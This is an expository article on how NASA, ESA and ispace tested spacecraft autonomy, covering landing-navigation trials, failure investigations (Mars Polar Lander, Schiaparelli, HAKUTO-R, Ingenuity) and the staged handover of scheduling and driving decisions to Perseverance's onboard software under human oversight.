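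The explanation is reasonable, but the team chose it after seeing the errors, and the case count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Even 1,913 independent successes would only show an error rate below 0.16%, which doesn't meet the 0.1% requirement. These cases were far from independent, since they reused pictures from five runs in the same month and desert. The flights provided good evidence that the camera and software worked with real terrain, but the team relied on simulation for the error rate.

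On Mars, the software correctly measured the sideways speed of both landers, Spirit and Opportunity. Opportunity's was small enough to ignore, but Spirit's would have pushed the airbags to their limit, and the thrusters removed it.

### A rocket over the Mojave

Tests of Perseverance's vision system also began on a helicopter. According to JPL's *Tricky Terrain* (2021), those flights covered many types of ground but could not reproduce the rapid descent. So the team moved to Xombie, a small Masten Space Systems rocket that takes off and lands vertically.

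Xombie flew twice in the Mojave, on 4 and 9 December 2014, to test the vision system together with a program that planned a fuel-saving path to the landing pad. It reached 325 metres each time. On the second flight it began to change course at a height of about 190 metres and landed on a pad 300 metres to the east, as JPL's *Successful Test Flights for Mars Landing Technology* (2015) reports. The helicopter tests of 2002 had only checked whether software could calculate the right answer from recorded pictures. Xombie steered by the vision system's estimates, so a wrong or late one would have sent it off course.

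Nikolas Trawny, who worked on the tests at JPL, said they "laid pretty much all remaining doubts to rest". Two successes are weak statistical evidence, though, because the exact version of the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 78% for the failure rate. Xombie also flew far below the heights at which the system would operate on Mars, where it was due to finish at about 2,000 metres or when the capsule released its back shell. The flights were valuable because they could have exposed problems that the simulation had left out, such as vibration, delays between the parts or a blurred picture, and no such problems appeared.

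NASA then accepted the system for the mission, and the team built the version that would fly. In 2019 a helicopter carried a copy over the mountains of Death Valley for a final check. JPL describes these field tests as one of three kinds of testing, along with simulation and laboratory tests of the hardware.

### Correcting the models after landing

On 18 February 2021 Perseverance landed 5 metres from the spot its computer had chosen, within the required 60 metres. Before the landing, Chen, Casoliva and colleagues had divided this allowance between errors in the map and the choice of target, drift after the last comparison with the map, and imperfect steering. Their best estimate of the total error was 33 metres (*Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy*, 2021). When they repeated the analysis with flight data, it came to 8.53 metres or better.

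They take the close match between 8.53 and 5 metres as a sign that the simulations were accurate. This gives the method some support, but the real forecast was 33 metres, which turned out to be cautious. We can't tell from a single landing how cautious it was, because a forecast that allows for bad luck should usually be larger than the actual error.

Engineers had more to correct after Curiosity's landing. Its radar detected the ground from farther away than the main simulation allowed, because the team had used a pessimistic model for an instrument that had never flown at Mars. A more detailed model, based on field tests of the radar, had predicted this. The capsule also slowed down less than expected just before the parachute opened. The wait for the parachute was 19.25 seconds instead of 17, which lost the capsule about 340 metres of height. This did not matter because the crater floor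 was low enough, but Way could not fully explain the difference and recommended further study.

The most dangerous surprise was that the computer's value for gravity was slightly too high for the landing site. As the rover hung on its cables, the landing system stopped using four of its six radar beams, in case they detected the rover instead of the ground. The other two could not measure vertical speed by themselves, so the computer had to calculate it from the accelerometers and its value for gravity. That value was wrong by about 450 millionths of Earth's gravity, but the resulting error in speed built up, and the rover touched down about 0.1 metres per second slower than the intended 0.75.

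A slower touchdown was harmless, but an equal error in the other direction would have brought the rover down at or above its limit of 0.85 metres per second and could have damaged the wheels and suspension. The team could be pessimistic about the radar, because a shorter range was clearly worse, but they needed the correct value for gravity. A more detailed gravity model had been available before the flight, but the simulation used a simpler one because nobody had fully appreciated how much this mattered. When engineers added the detailed model afterwards, the slowest simulated touchdowns became 0.08 metres per second slower. Way suggests keeping at least three radar beams in use until touchdown, so that future landings won't depend on the assumed value for gravity.

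Way, Dutta and colleagues (2022) made the same comparison for Perseverance in *Assessment of the Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation*, partly to find where later missions can safely reduce their allowances for uncertainty. Engineers have been through this cycle with POST2 on several Mars landings since Pathfinder. They are also using it for Dragonfly, a rotorcraft bound for Saturn's moon Titan (Pensado, Winski and colleagues, 2025, *Dragonfly Mission Entry and Descent Modeling and Simulation Overview*). Only one probe, Huygens in 2005, has landed on Titan, so they have much less flight data for correcting their models.

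## What happened when flight went beyond what had been tested?

Model checkers and landing simulations cover only the cases that engineers have put into them. Treating those cases as the only ones is a closed-world assumption. Raymond Reiter introduced the term in database logic in 1978 for the rule that any basic fact that does not follow from the database counts as false. For example, an airline's database lists only the flights that exist. If a customer asks for a direct flight from Oslo to Lima and the database contains none, the program returns "no", although no entry rules such a flight out.

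The rule is safe for an airline because the airline decides which flights exist. Engineers on a space project can't control conditions such as the wind on Mars. They still have to limit the list of conditions they consider, because they can't test or prove anything about conditions they haven't described. They list the faults the software must handle, the range of readings each sensor may give, and the commands that may arrive and in what order. They also model the terrain.

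NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999, shows how a gap in such a list can go unnoticed. Its software was supposed to switch to a backup receiver if no commands arrived for a set time. After landing, however, the timer would not run until a command arrived, so if the receiver had failed during the descent, the timer would never have triggered the switch. Testers missed this because they always sent commands after the simulated landing to set up the fault they wanted to study. A separate timed sequence could have made the switch a few days later, and a different error probably destroyed the lander before this one could matter.

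### Mars Polar Lander and the unfolding legs

The lander had to stop its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or it might tip over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor that detected contact. The software read every sensor 100 times a second and treated two consecutive contact readings as a touchdown. Because engineers knew that a sensor might fail, the software checked each one at a height of 40 metres, just before it began to act on the readings, and ignored any that already showed contact. This protected the lander only if a faulty sensor was still showing contact at that moment.

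The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could make a sensor signal contact for a few hundredths of a second. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), this probably caused the crash:

| Moment | Sensor reading | Stored touchdown flag | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before entry | no contact | false | starts reading the sensors |
| Legs unfold | contact, briefly | true | records a touchdown but cannot act on it yet |
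| Jolt ends | no contact | true | leaves the flag as it is |
| 40 metres | no contact | true | judges the sensor healthy and enables engine shutdown |
| Next reading | no contact | true | stops the engines |

The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second. With its engines off, it would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4. One extra line of code to reset the flag to false before each new decision would have prevented this, and engineers added that line to the software for the next lander.

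The lander sent no telemetry during its descent, so the evidence comes from ground tests, in which the false signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. With a reading every 10 milliseconds, a signal shorter than 10 milliseconds never produces two readings of contact, one of 16 has a 60% chance of doing so, and one of 20 or more always does. JPL's review board had engineers unfold the legs of the next lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber. Each time, at least one leg gave a signal that would have stopped the engines. The board had "little doubt" about the cause, though it listed six other failures it could not rule out.

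The project had left out the telemetry to save money. The board considered this defensible for one project but not for the Mars programme, because the loss provided so little information for later landers.

In June 1998, engineers ran a test that might have exposed the error, unfolding the legs with the flight software running. But the sensors were wired incorrectly, so the software received no signals from them. Technicians corrected the wiring and confirmed that pushing on a footpad registered as a touchdown, but they did not unfold the legs again. A test of the legs a year earlier had recorded the false signals. Programmers reviewed the touchdown code line by line two weeks after that test, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the review, and nobody there knew about the signals.

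The written requirements also had a gap. JPL traced it to a system requirement that the software must not use the touchdown readings until the spacecraft was 12 metres above the surface, a height later changed to 40 metres. This requirement was meant to guard against false signals but did not mention them, and engineers left it out of the software's own specification. They did keep the requirement to start reading the sensors before entry. It was there because sudden changes in processor load had caused trouble on earlier missions, but it helped to create the problem with false signals.

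A mistake during a test of the next lander finally revealed the error. An engineer pressed the simulated-touchdown button too early and let go at once. Later in the test, the engines shut down before the simulated landing.

### Schiaparelli and the negative altitude

ESA's demonstration lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. Unlike Mars Polar Lander, it sent telemetry during its descent, so investigators could reconstruct most of it. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) presents the inquiry's findings.

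Engineers had expected the capsule to turn slowly enough under its parachute for its motion sensor to measure the rotation. If it turned too fast, the sensor would raise a warning, which they believed would last 15 milliseconds. They also assumed that if the motion sensor and radar readings conflicted, the radar would be at fault.

The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the capsule began to swing back and forth about 2.5 times a second. For a moment it turned faster than the sensor could measure. The warning this triggered lasted far too long, and while it lasted, the software calculated the capsule's orientation as if it were turning steadily in one direction at the sensor's maximum rate. By the time the warning ended, the estimate was off by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down. A steady turn of 150 degrees per second adds up to only about 2 degrees in 15 milliseconds,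 but reaches 165 degrees in just over a second.

The swinging soon died down, and the radar later measured the distance to the ground correctly. The software calculated height by multiplying that distance by the cosine of the angle between the radar beam and the vertical. If the beam points straight down and measures 4 kilometres, the correct angle is 0 degrees and the height is 4 kilometres. If the software uses an angle of 165 degrees instead, the cosine is about −0.97 and the calculated height is −3.9 kilometres.

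The software detected that the radar and the motion sensor disagreed. After five seconds it used the radar readings anyway, because landing without them was impossible, but it kept the wrong orientation. The negative height met the condition for releasing the parachute. The thrusters then fired, and the software was to stop them once the lander's combined energy of height and motion fell below a threshold. At an assumed 80 metres per second, each kilogram of the lander would have 3,200 joules of energy from motion, but a height of −3.9 kilometres contributes about −14,500 joules, making the total negative. The software switched the thrusters off after three seconds, the earliest it was allowed to. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned time as 30 seconds. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the surface at about 150 metres per second.

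A fairly simple test could have caught this. When the sensor was delivered, nobody measured how long its warning lasted, and nobody later tested the sensor beyond its limit. The main test bench couldn't feed simulated motion into the sensor. The landing simulation couldn't reveal the problem either, because its parachute model left out how a parachute's area pulses at supersonic speed. After the crash, NASA engineers ran random simulations with their own more detailed model, and many cases exceeded the sensor's limit. ESA had cancelled a high-altitude drop test, but the inquiry concluded it would not have helped, because the parachute would have opened below the speed of sound.

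The inquiry also considered what would have happened if the warning had lasted 15 milliseconds. Schiaparelli would probably have landed, and engineers would probably never have learned that their parachute model was wrong. A successful flight is therefore weaker evidence for the assumptions behind it than it seems.

### HAKUTO-R and the crater rim

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander, HAKUTO-R Mission 1, on 26 April 2023. The lander estimated its height from its motion and compared the estimate with an altimeter reading. If the two differed by too much, the software treated the altimeter as faulty and stopped using it. This precaution made sense over fairly level ground, where the measured height should not jump.

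On the way to the landing site, the lander crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 kilometres high. ispace (2023) found that the measured height rose sharply, as it should have, and that the software rejected the altimeter's readings from then on. The lander completed its planned braking and slowed to a landing speed of less than 1 metre per second while it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

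ispace had changed the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021. Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation* reports that the company found the new site more interesting. It was Atlas, a crater more than 80 kilometres wide. Engineers had run many simulated landings, but ispace acknowledged that these did not adequately include the terrain along the route. Repeating the simulations for the new route, with the actual shape of the crater rim, would probably have shown the software rejecting the altimeter's readings, and would have required no new knowledge of the Moon.

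ispace modified the software for its second lander and chose the approach to the site more carefully, according to Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*. The second lander also crashed, in June 2025.

### Ingenuity and the bare sand

JPL built Ingenuity, the small helicopter that Perseverance carried to Mars, for up to five test flights in 30 days. It made 72 flights in almost three years. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) explains that the helicopter estimated its movement from motion sensors, whose small errors add up over time. A Kalman filter, a standard way to combine uncertain measurements, corrected the estimate using ground features tracked by a camera and height readings from an altimeter.

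Ingenuity's camera system was designed for flat, pebbly ground. By its last flights, the helicopter had reached steep sand ripples with few features to track. On 22 December 2023, Flight 70 crossed the widest stretch of such ground it had yet flown over (pictured in JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70*, 2024). Travis Brown, the team's chief engineer, later told SpaceNews and others that the navigation system was "starting to struggle". The trouble triggered an emergency landing on Flight 71.

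The emergency landing was a weak safeguard, because the helicopter needed to know its sideways speed to land safely and relied on the camera for that. It touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the speed it was built for, but seemed undamaged. On 18 January 2024 the team sent it on a short vertical hop to find out where it was. It climbed to 12 metres and began its descent after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter most likely hit the side of a ripple while moving sideways, tipped over sharply and snapped all four rotor blades. Investigators had little telemetry and could not rule out that fatigue or damage from Flight 71 had broken the blades just before landing.

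Engineers already knew that tracking could fail over bare sand, though test flights over sand on Earth could have shown where it would fail. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) recounts that a similar method failed on sol 235 of the Mars Exploration Rover mission because the camera could see too few features. Rover operators avoid the problem by pointing the camera at rougher ground, which Ingenuity's operators could not do because its camera was fixed to face downwards.

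The team had also seen warning signs on Mars during Flights 70 and 71. According to a first-hand account in The Space Review, most of the team had wanted to keep pushing the helicopter's limits until it failed, because its purpose was to teach engineers about flying on Mars. This was reasonable for an experiment that had already far exceeded its plan. The engineers of the three landers, by contrast, did not know that their spacecraft were leaving the conditions they had tested.

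### Coding errors and wrong requirements

A coding error is a mismatch between a program and its specification. The Remote Agent's deadlock came from a coding error that let an event arrive in the gap before a task went to sleep, which the programmers never intended. When a requirement is wrong, the program matches its specification, but the specification itself contains the error.

Schiaparelli belongs mainly in the latter group. ESA's software specialists concluded that its flight software had performed as expected. The software did contain a sign error, but this came from an incomplete requirement, and tests after the flight showed that it made no difference to the crash. HAKUTO-R's filter also worked as its designers had intended, rejecting readings far from the estimate. Mars Polar Lander is harder to classify. Its code violated the system requirement about the height at which to start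 using the sensors, but the programmers worked from a software specification that omitted this requirement.

Model checking is much better at finding coding errors, for a reason that its usual notation makes clear. A successful check establishes that

*M* ∥ *E* ⊨ *φ*

where *M* is the model of the software, *E* is the model of its surroundings, and *φ* is the property to check. The formula means that *φ* holds whenever *M* runs in surroundings that behave like *E*. A coding error is in *M*, which engineers build from the program, so the search can find it. The checker takes *E* and *φ* as given. If the real surroundings do something that *E* doesn't allow, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the spacecraft.

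The touchdown software is a small example of how much a check depends on *E*. Its six variables had two possible values each, so one leg has at most 64 combinations, which a checker could search almost instantly. Suppose *φ* is the rule that the engines stop only after two readings of contact below 40 metres. If the modelled sensor either works perfectly or is stuck on from the start, the search finds no violation. If the sensor may also show contact briefly at any height, the checker soon produces the sequence that probably destroyed the lander. To find the error, an engineer would have had to include the missing requirement and model sensor behaviour that was not on the project's list.

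Allowing every possible misbehaviour doesn't work either. If all the sensors could falsely show contact at any moment, engineers could not guarantee that any software relying on them would stop the engines only on the ground. Engineers must exclude some behaviour to prove anything useful, and they can judge what is safe to exclude only if they know the hardware.

Chien reports anomalies from Earth Observing One, mostly in systems engineering, which suggest that these problems are common even when nothing crashes. He also points out that the specifications used in a proof may need verification and validation too. Checking them would require another standard, so at some point people have to judge directly whether a description of the world is right.

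### Wider margins

One remedy is to leave more room between expected conditions and the limits of the hardware. Schiaparelli's random simulations had already produced turning rates above 150 degrees per second, but engineers did not investigate what would happen if several influences were at their worst together. Random simulation rarely finds such combinations. The chance that five independent quantities all fall in the worst 1% of their ranges is one in ten billion per run. Tolker-Nielsen recommends adding worst-case analysis, in which engineers combine the worst plausible value of each important quantity. For parachutes, where the physics is hard to model, the report suggests a simple oscillating force whose size and direction engineers can vary.

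A margin covers quantities that engineers know about but can't predict exactly, not things missing from the model, such as a cliff on the route. Margins can also conflict with each other. Mars Polar Lander's software could have ignored every false signal lasting up to 33 milliseconds by requiring five readings of contact in a row instead of two. But the fifth reading could have come as late as 50 milliseconds after touchdown, using up all the time allowed for stopping the engines.

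### Plausibility checks

A plausibility check compares a value with what is physically possible. The Schiaparelli inquiry recommended checking that altitude is never negative and doesn't drop from 3.7 kilometres to below ground in one second. It also recommended comparing measurements with the timeline predicted before the flight. The software could also have recognised that its estimate of the capsule's orientation was wrong, because a capsule facing the sky would not have received radar echoes from the ground.

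Such checks can catch impossible values even if nobody foresaw the cause. The software then needs a fallback, which Schiaparelli's lacked. The inquiry board believed the lander could still have used its radar to work out which way was down, and might have landed safely.

HAKUTO-R shows the danger of a check that is too strict. Its software rejected a sudden change in altitude, using a check similar to those the Schiaparelli inquiry recommended, but the change was real. A check against negative altitude is safer because it depends only on the definition of ground level, while a limit on how fast altitude may change also depends on the terrain. Engineers can reduce the risk by letting the software use a rejected sensor again, for example if its later readings are consistent with each other.

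### Fault injection

In fault injection, testers deliberately give the software bad data or make components fail. JPL found that Mars Polar Lander's software had not been through complete fault-injection testing, and recommended it for future missions. The project had injected one relevant fault, a touchdown sensor that was always on. The software handled it correctly, which gave engineers some confidence in a design that would fail if the sensor came on only briefly. The engineer who pressed the touchdown button too early on the next lander in effect injected this second fault by accident.

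Fault injection can reveal bad responses to faults that testers think of, and randomly varying timing and duration can reveal bad responses to some that they don't. But testers can inject only what the testbed can represent. Schiaparelli's test bench had no way to feed excessive motion into the sensor, so engineers would have had to add that capability before they could test this case.

### Independent review

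Outside experts may know something the project team does not. NASA had wind-tunnel and flight data showing that supersonic parachutes move violently, and the Schiaparelli inquiry recommended having NASA review the parachute model for ESA's next lander. Such a review is more useful than a second reading of the same documents, because the reviewers would use their own model and experience.

More than 50 senior JPL experts reviewed Mars Polar Lander's descent in the weeks before it arrived, after NASA had lost the lander's companion orbiter. They drew up a tree of possible failures that included a false touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, described the software and its tests to them, and they accepted that description. The experts had correctly identified the danger, but the software did not behave as described. They could have found this out only by examining the code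 closely or running it with a brief false signal.

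## How was decision authority handed to onboard software step by step?

A lander has to use all its autonomy the first time it reaches Mars, but a satellite or rover that works for years can start with less. Engineers can let its software make a few decisions where a mistake would do little harm, study the telemetry, and hand over more decisions later. NASA did this with the Earth Observing One (EO-1) satellite and then with its Mars rovers. An onboard planner has scheduled nearly all of the Perseverance rover's work since October 2023.

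### EO-1 and its choice of pictures

EO-1 orbited close to Earth, and people on the ground planned its observations well in advance. In 2003, after its operators had worked with it for about three years, a team from JPL added the Autonomous Sciencecraft, a set of programs that could change the plan on board. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a volcano. If the software found signs of an eruption in a picture, it could schedule more pictures of the same place. It could also select the most valuable data to send to Earth, which saved radio time.

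A planner called CASPER fitted each new observation into the schedule, planning several orbits ahead. A second program, SCL, turned the planned activities into detailed commands and reacted to events within seconds. The satellite's original flight software then handled these commands the same way as commands from Earth.

The Autonomous Sciencecraft could command the satellite only during periods the operators had cleared. All its commands passed through one small program, so operators could cut it off at a single point, as they could with the Remote Agent. The original flight software could still reject a dangerous command from any source or put the satellite into safe mode. Operators typically had eight ten-minute contacts a day, or about 6% of the time. The software therefore worked unsupervised for hours, but people could review its actions the same day.

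The safety review of more than 80 hazards led to safeguards at up to four levels. Cichy and colleagues show how this worked for two of the hazards:

| Level | An instrument stays on too long and overheats | An instrument faces the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Check that a command to switch off follows soon enough after each command to switch on | Check which way the satellite points whenever the instrument covers are open |
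| Planner (CASPER) | Schedule both commands together, within the time limit | Plan turns only for times when the covers are closed |
| Executive (SCL) | Time the instrument and switch it off at the limit | Refuse to start a turn while the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shut the instrument down | Enter safe mode |

The time limit was 19 minutes for one main instrument and 60 minutes for the other. If each of the four levels independently missed a given mistake one time in ten, all four would miss it one time in 10,000.

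The levels were not fully independent, however, because the team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's rules. This kept the two programs consistent, but an error in a rule would appear in both. Cichy and colleagues write that an instrument's cover must be open during calibration, while in their example the planner's rule and the generated check both require the value "closed". This may be a mistake in the article or a quirk of naming. If it had been a real error, the second check could not have caught it. The original flight software was a better safeguard because other people had written and tested it earlier.

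### Testing the satellite's new software

Since EO-1 was already flying, the team could give the CASPER planner old requests for pictures and compare its commands with those the ground team had sent for the same requests. If two commands came in a different order, CASPER's description of the satellite might be missing a rule. The team also played recorded telemetry back to the software to check whether the satellite had responded as the software predicted. They started with simple tasks such as calibrating instruments, and later added observations, data transmission and turns.

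The project was a demonstration with little time or money for testing, so the team concentrated on safety. They could tolerate a missed picture but not damage to the satellite. They set out to show that CASPER's plans obeyed both its own rules and SCL's, that SCL never issued a command that broke the satellite's limits, and that the rules described the real satellite correctly. Each test case covered seven days of operations. Testers varied the satellite's starting state and the goals it received, using normal, unusual and extreme values, and simulators changed conditions during each run.

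*Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) describes how the software handled anomalies in flight. SCL checked the satellite's state before each command, confirmed that the command had arrived, and checked again when its effect was due. If the satellite was not ready, SCL could usually wait, but not indefinitely, because later commands depended on earlier ones. CASPER could respond to larger problems by changing the plan, for instance by dropping low-priority observations when the satellite was using more of a resource than expected. When the software could not diagnose a problem, engineers requested detailed logs from the satellite.

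The team had planned a six-month trial, with more autonomy in each phase. The trial went so well that the Autonomous Sciencecraft became EO-1's main operations software until the mission ended in 2017. The systems-engineering problems that Chien reports came to light in flight, which is a good reason to run trials in phases. The team later flew Livingstone 2, a successor to the Remote Agent's fault-diagnosis program, as a further experiment, but never used it operationally.

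### AEGIS and the choice of rocks

AEGIS was the first software on Mars with similar authority to choose scientific targets. A rover takes a wide picture, and AEGIS searches it for rocks that match criteria set by scientists, such as a certain brightness or shape. It then points an instrument with a narrow field of view at the best match. The rover can therefore study a rock before anyone on Earth has seen the picture.

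Engineers developed AEGIS for two instruments on the Mars Exploration Rovers, but one, an infrared spectrometer, failed before the software was ready for it. They then adapted AEGIS for the ChemCam instrument on Curiosity and SuperCam on Perseverance. They repeated the full range of tests for each adaptation, even though the software had already worked on an earlier mission.

AEGIS selects a target but does not decide what makes a target interesting. A poor choice usually wastes one observation, so engineers could accept a program that sometimes chose badly as long as it never pointed an instrument somewhere harmful.

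### Steering between waypoints

Driving is riskier, since a bad choice can leave a rover stuck for good. Early rovers checked the ground slowly and had little autonomy. Sojourner measured the terrain ahead at 20 points. Spirit and Opportunity could drive at most half a metre before stopping to work out the next move, according to SpaceWar. Perseverance has a second computer for processing pictures, so it can plan its path while moving, and it measures 600,000 points each time it scans the terrain.

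In Perseverance's first Martian year, its navigation software, AutoNav, evaluated the terrain for 88% of the 17.7 kilometres driven (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*). On 11 October 2026, the rover reached 45.22 kilometres and broke Opportunity's record for distance driven on another world. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports AutoNav's share as more than 90%, compared with about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity.

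Evaluating terrain is not the same as steering, however. Maimone, Verma and colleagues, in *Roving on the Edge*, divide the distance up to 11 December 2025 by what the rover was allowed to do:

| Driving mode | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steers around hazards and forbidden zones by itself | 31,857 m | 75.3% |
| Checks the ground and stops at an obstacle | 257 m | 0.6% |
| Follows the path sent from Earth | 9,911 m | 23.4% |

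The rover therefore chose its own path for about three-quarters of the distance. For at least another 14%, it apparently mapped the ground but still followed the path sent from Earth. Human planners also draw the forbidden zones and choose the waypoints that the rover steers between. For two drives in December 2025, they tried waypoints from generative AI instead (*Perseverance rover completes first AI planned drive on Mars*, 2026).

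### Raising the limits on driving

When Perseverance landed, AutoNav was not allowed to climb slopes steeper than 16 degrees. Engineers had set this limit from the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand. It made little difference on the crater floor, but in spring 2024 the rover reached steeper and rockier ground where AutoNav could not drive at all for about two months.

A team at JPL then looked for limits it could safely relax. Monte Carlo studies showed that a higher tilt limit would not harm AutoNav's overall performance. Later that year the rover used autonomous navigation to climb slopes of more than 20 degrees on its way out of the crater, which no Mars rover had attempted.

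Some of the improvements needed new code, which was hard to test. Engineers had removed several motors from the full-sized test rover to find out how long they would last, so it could not drive for months. The project sent the new software to Mars anyway, and the rover on Mars began using it in August 2025. But the team kept each new driving feature switched off until it had passed its tests, and some tests were still going on months later.

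On one drive, planners removed a safeguard from Perseverance. The rover measures how far it has actually moved by tracking features in its pictures, much as Ingenuity did. This works 99.83% of the time. In late 2024, the rover came to 75 metres of ground with so few features that the method failed 34 times, or 42% of all its failures up to December 2025. On two sols the rover stopped and waited for instructions. For its third drive on this ground, planners disabled the usual stop and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They did so because the ground had been firm and the rover was designed to be able to free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. The measurements kept failing for the first 26 metres and then recovered.

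Here people gave the software more freedom for one drive, on ground they had studied, and they had a specific reason to think the rover would survive a mistake. They could do this because a rover that loses track of its position can stop safely, whereas the Ingenuity helicopter would still have had to land.

The rover can now find its own position on a map made from orbit, a job that people on Earth used to do. Errors in its estimated position build up as it drives, so being able to correct them itself should allow drives of a kilometre or more within one plan. The program runs on a commercial processor whose memory has at least 46 unreliable bits. Engineers blocked off the affected areas and made the rover repeat the calculation until two results agreed to within about 10 centimetres. In February 2026, the first attempt failed, the next two agreed, and the rover accepted the answer.

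### Letting the rover set its own timetable

Until 2023, every Mars rover followed a daily schedule with fixed times for activities, sleep and heating. Planners couldn't predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so they allowed plenty of extra time. A study of Curiosity found that its activities took, on average, 28% less time than planned. The rover often stayed awake with nothing to do, which drained its battery.

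Perseverance's On Board Planner works from a more flexible plan. Operators list up to 100 activities and give each a priority, a range of permitted times, and any conditions, such as "take this picture only after the drive". The planner then schedules them using a deliberately simple method. If an activity ends early, the planner can start the next one sooner or send the rover to sleep. If an activity runs late, the planner can delay the others, or drop one and try to reschedule it. The planner also decides when to heat motors and instruments before use.

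People on the mission still decide what the rover does. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, recalls the team telling scientists that the planner could adjust the timing of an observation, but that the scientists would still choose its content and when it was allowed to happen. Operators also set limits such as the lowest permitted battery charge, and a drive's commands can end the drive if the charge falls too low.

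### Replaying days that Perseverance had already lived through

Even so, a day run by the planner could unfold in a huge number of ways. On Mars, the planner has made between five and 55 schedules per sol. If each new schedule could turn out in only two ways, 16 of them would allow 65,536 versions of the same sol. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) gives this as the reason for testing abilities one at a time. EO-1's testers had relied more on whole scenarios, but a rover's activities and surroundings vary more than a satellite's.

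The campaign for the first release covered 154 requirements in 32 groups of tests (called "verification activities"). *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, describes a test in which the rover could run activity C only if A succeeded and B finished. An engineer made A fail on purpose. The planner correctly dropped C from the schedule but still ran the later activities D and E, which did not need C to succeed, so the failure did not end the rover's work for the day.

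Another test covered plans that refer to an activity that doesn't exist, as when an operator mistypes a name. The planner has to treat any condition about an unknown activity as unmet, even a negative one. Suppose activity B may run if A has succeeded or if X is not on the schedule, and no activity called X exists. B can then run only if A succeeds. Under the closed-world rule for databases, X would count as not scheduled, so B could run without A. The planner's rule means that a mistyped name may prevent an activity from running but cannot let one start too soon.

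Most of this testing took place in 2022, after Perseverance had worked on Mars for over a year. The team could therefore convert real plans from sols 100 to 600 to the new format and see how the planner would have handled them. Reich and Chien report that the team dropped its formal Monte Carlo tests because it had these real plans and data, but that such tests would have been critical if the rover had needed the planner at landing.

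This was a reasonable choice, but not a complete substitute. Real plans contain combinations of activities that testers might never think of, and real temperatures don't depend on a model of Mars. However, 500 sols is only about three-quarters of a Martian year, and the replays could not include unusual conditions that didn't occur in that time. A replay also can't reproduce the day exactly. If the planner starts a drive an hour earlier than the rover did, the simulation has to estimate how cold the motors would have been.

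The campaign found 57 problems, and the team resolved all of them, either by changing the code and repeating the test or by using a workaround, such as a new rule for operators. Several of the most serious problems involved heating, which is complicated because the time needed depends on the temperature and because a second device controls the heaters while the main computer sleeps. By early 2025, the team had also tested a second release, bringing the totals to 182 test cases and 59 problems. Six more problems had appeared in flight.

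### From thirty minutes to every sol

The planner then took control in stages, which the mission called "crawl, walk, run":

| Date | Stage | What the planner controlled |
|---|---|---|
| July and November 2022 | Tests with a full-sized rover on Earth | Observations, then also an autonomous drive |
| May–July 2023 | Short trial on Mars | About 30 minutes of dummy activities that moved nothing |
| | Longer trial on Mars | Dummy activities, plus radio sessions, sleep and heating |
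| | Full-day trial on Mars | One whole sol of real work |
| August 2023 | Rehearsal with the rover on Earth | Complete plans, prepared by the operations team as on a normal day |
| 5 October 2023 | First release | Start times, sleep and heating, but not the order of activities |
| Planned for spring 2024 | Second release | Also the order of activities, longer drives and optional extra work |

The three trials on Mars tested whether simulation results held on the real rover. They were much too short to reveal rare errors, but they could expose a difference between the testbeds and Perseverance, like the mismatched asteroid file on Deep Space 1, while the planner had little opportunity to do damage.

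Staff also had to learn a new way of working, and more than 150 of them took a seven-session course. For about the first six months, a specialist in the planner helped prepare each plan and study the results. The mission then divided the specialist's duties among the regular operations staff.

The first release kept activities in their original order, so operators could easily compare what the rover did with what they expected. Once they were used to this release and had seen it save energy, they pressed for fewer restrictions. The team tested the second release separately while the first was already working on Mars.

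JPL also permanently left some of the planner's abilities switched off, such as choosing between alternative versions of an activity and accounting for how much data the rover can store. Waldram explains that the benefit of these features did not justify the work of testing them and preparing operators to use them.

### Two years in control

By 25 September 2025 the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols, made 10,688 schedules and completed 11,864 activities (Chien, 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*). By December it had passed 400 plans and 700 sols, slightly more than a Martian year, and was still revising the schedule about 16 times a day (Chien, 2026, in a talk also called *Trusted AI on Mars*).

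Much of the benefit comes from work that would not have fitted into a fixed schedule. Operators can mark activities as optional, and the rover does them only if it has time and energy to spare. Over more than 300 sols, the planner completed 96% of these, which added about 7.7% to the rover's other activities. Some drives also went farther, including one that ran 70 metres longer than predicted and saved a sol.

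Two articles from October 2026 report that Perseverance has become more productive. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) cites a paper's finding that the planner has raised scientific productivity by more than 10%. In *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) write that idle time has fallen significantly, though Chien and Gaines helped create the planner. With only one Perseverance, nobody can run the old system beside the new one, so any such figure depends on an estimate of what the rover would otherwise have done. But the old schedules wasted so much time that a gain of about 10% is easy to believe.

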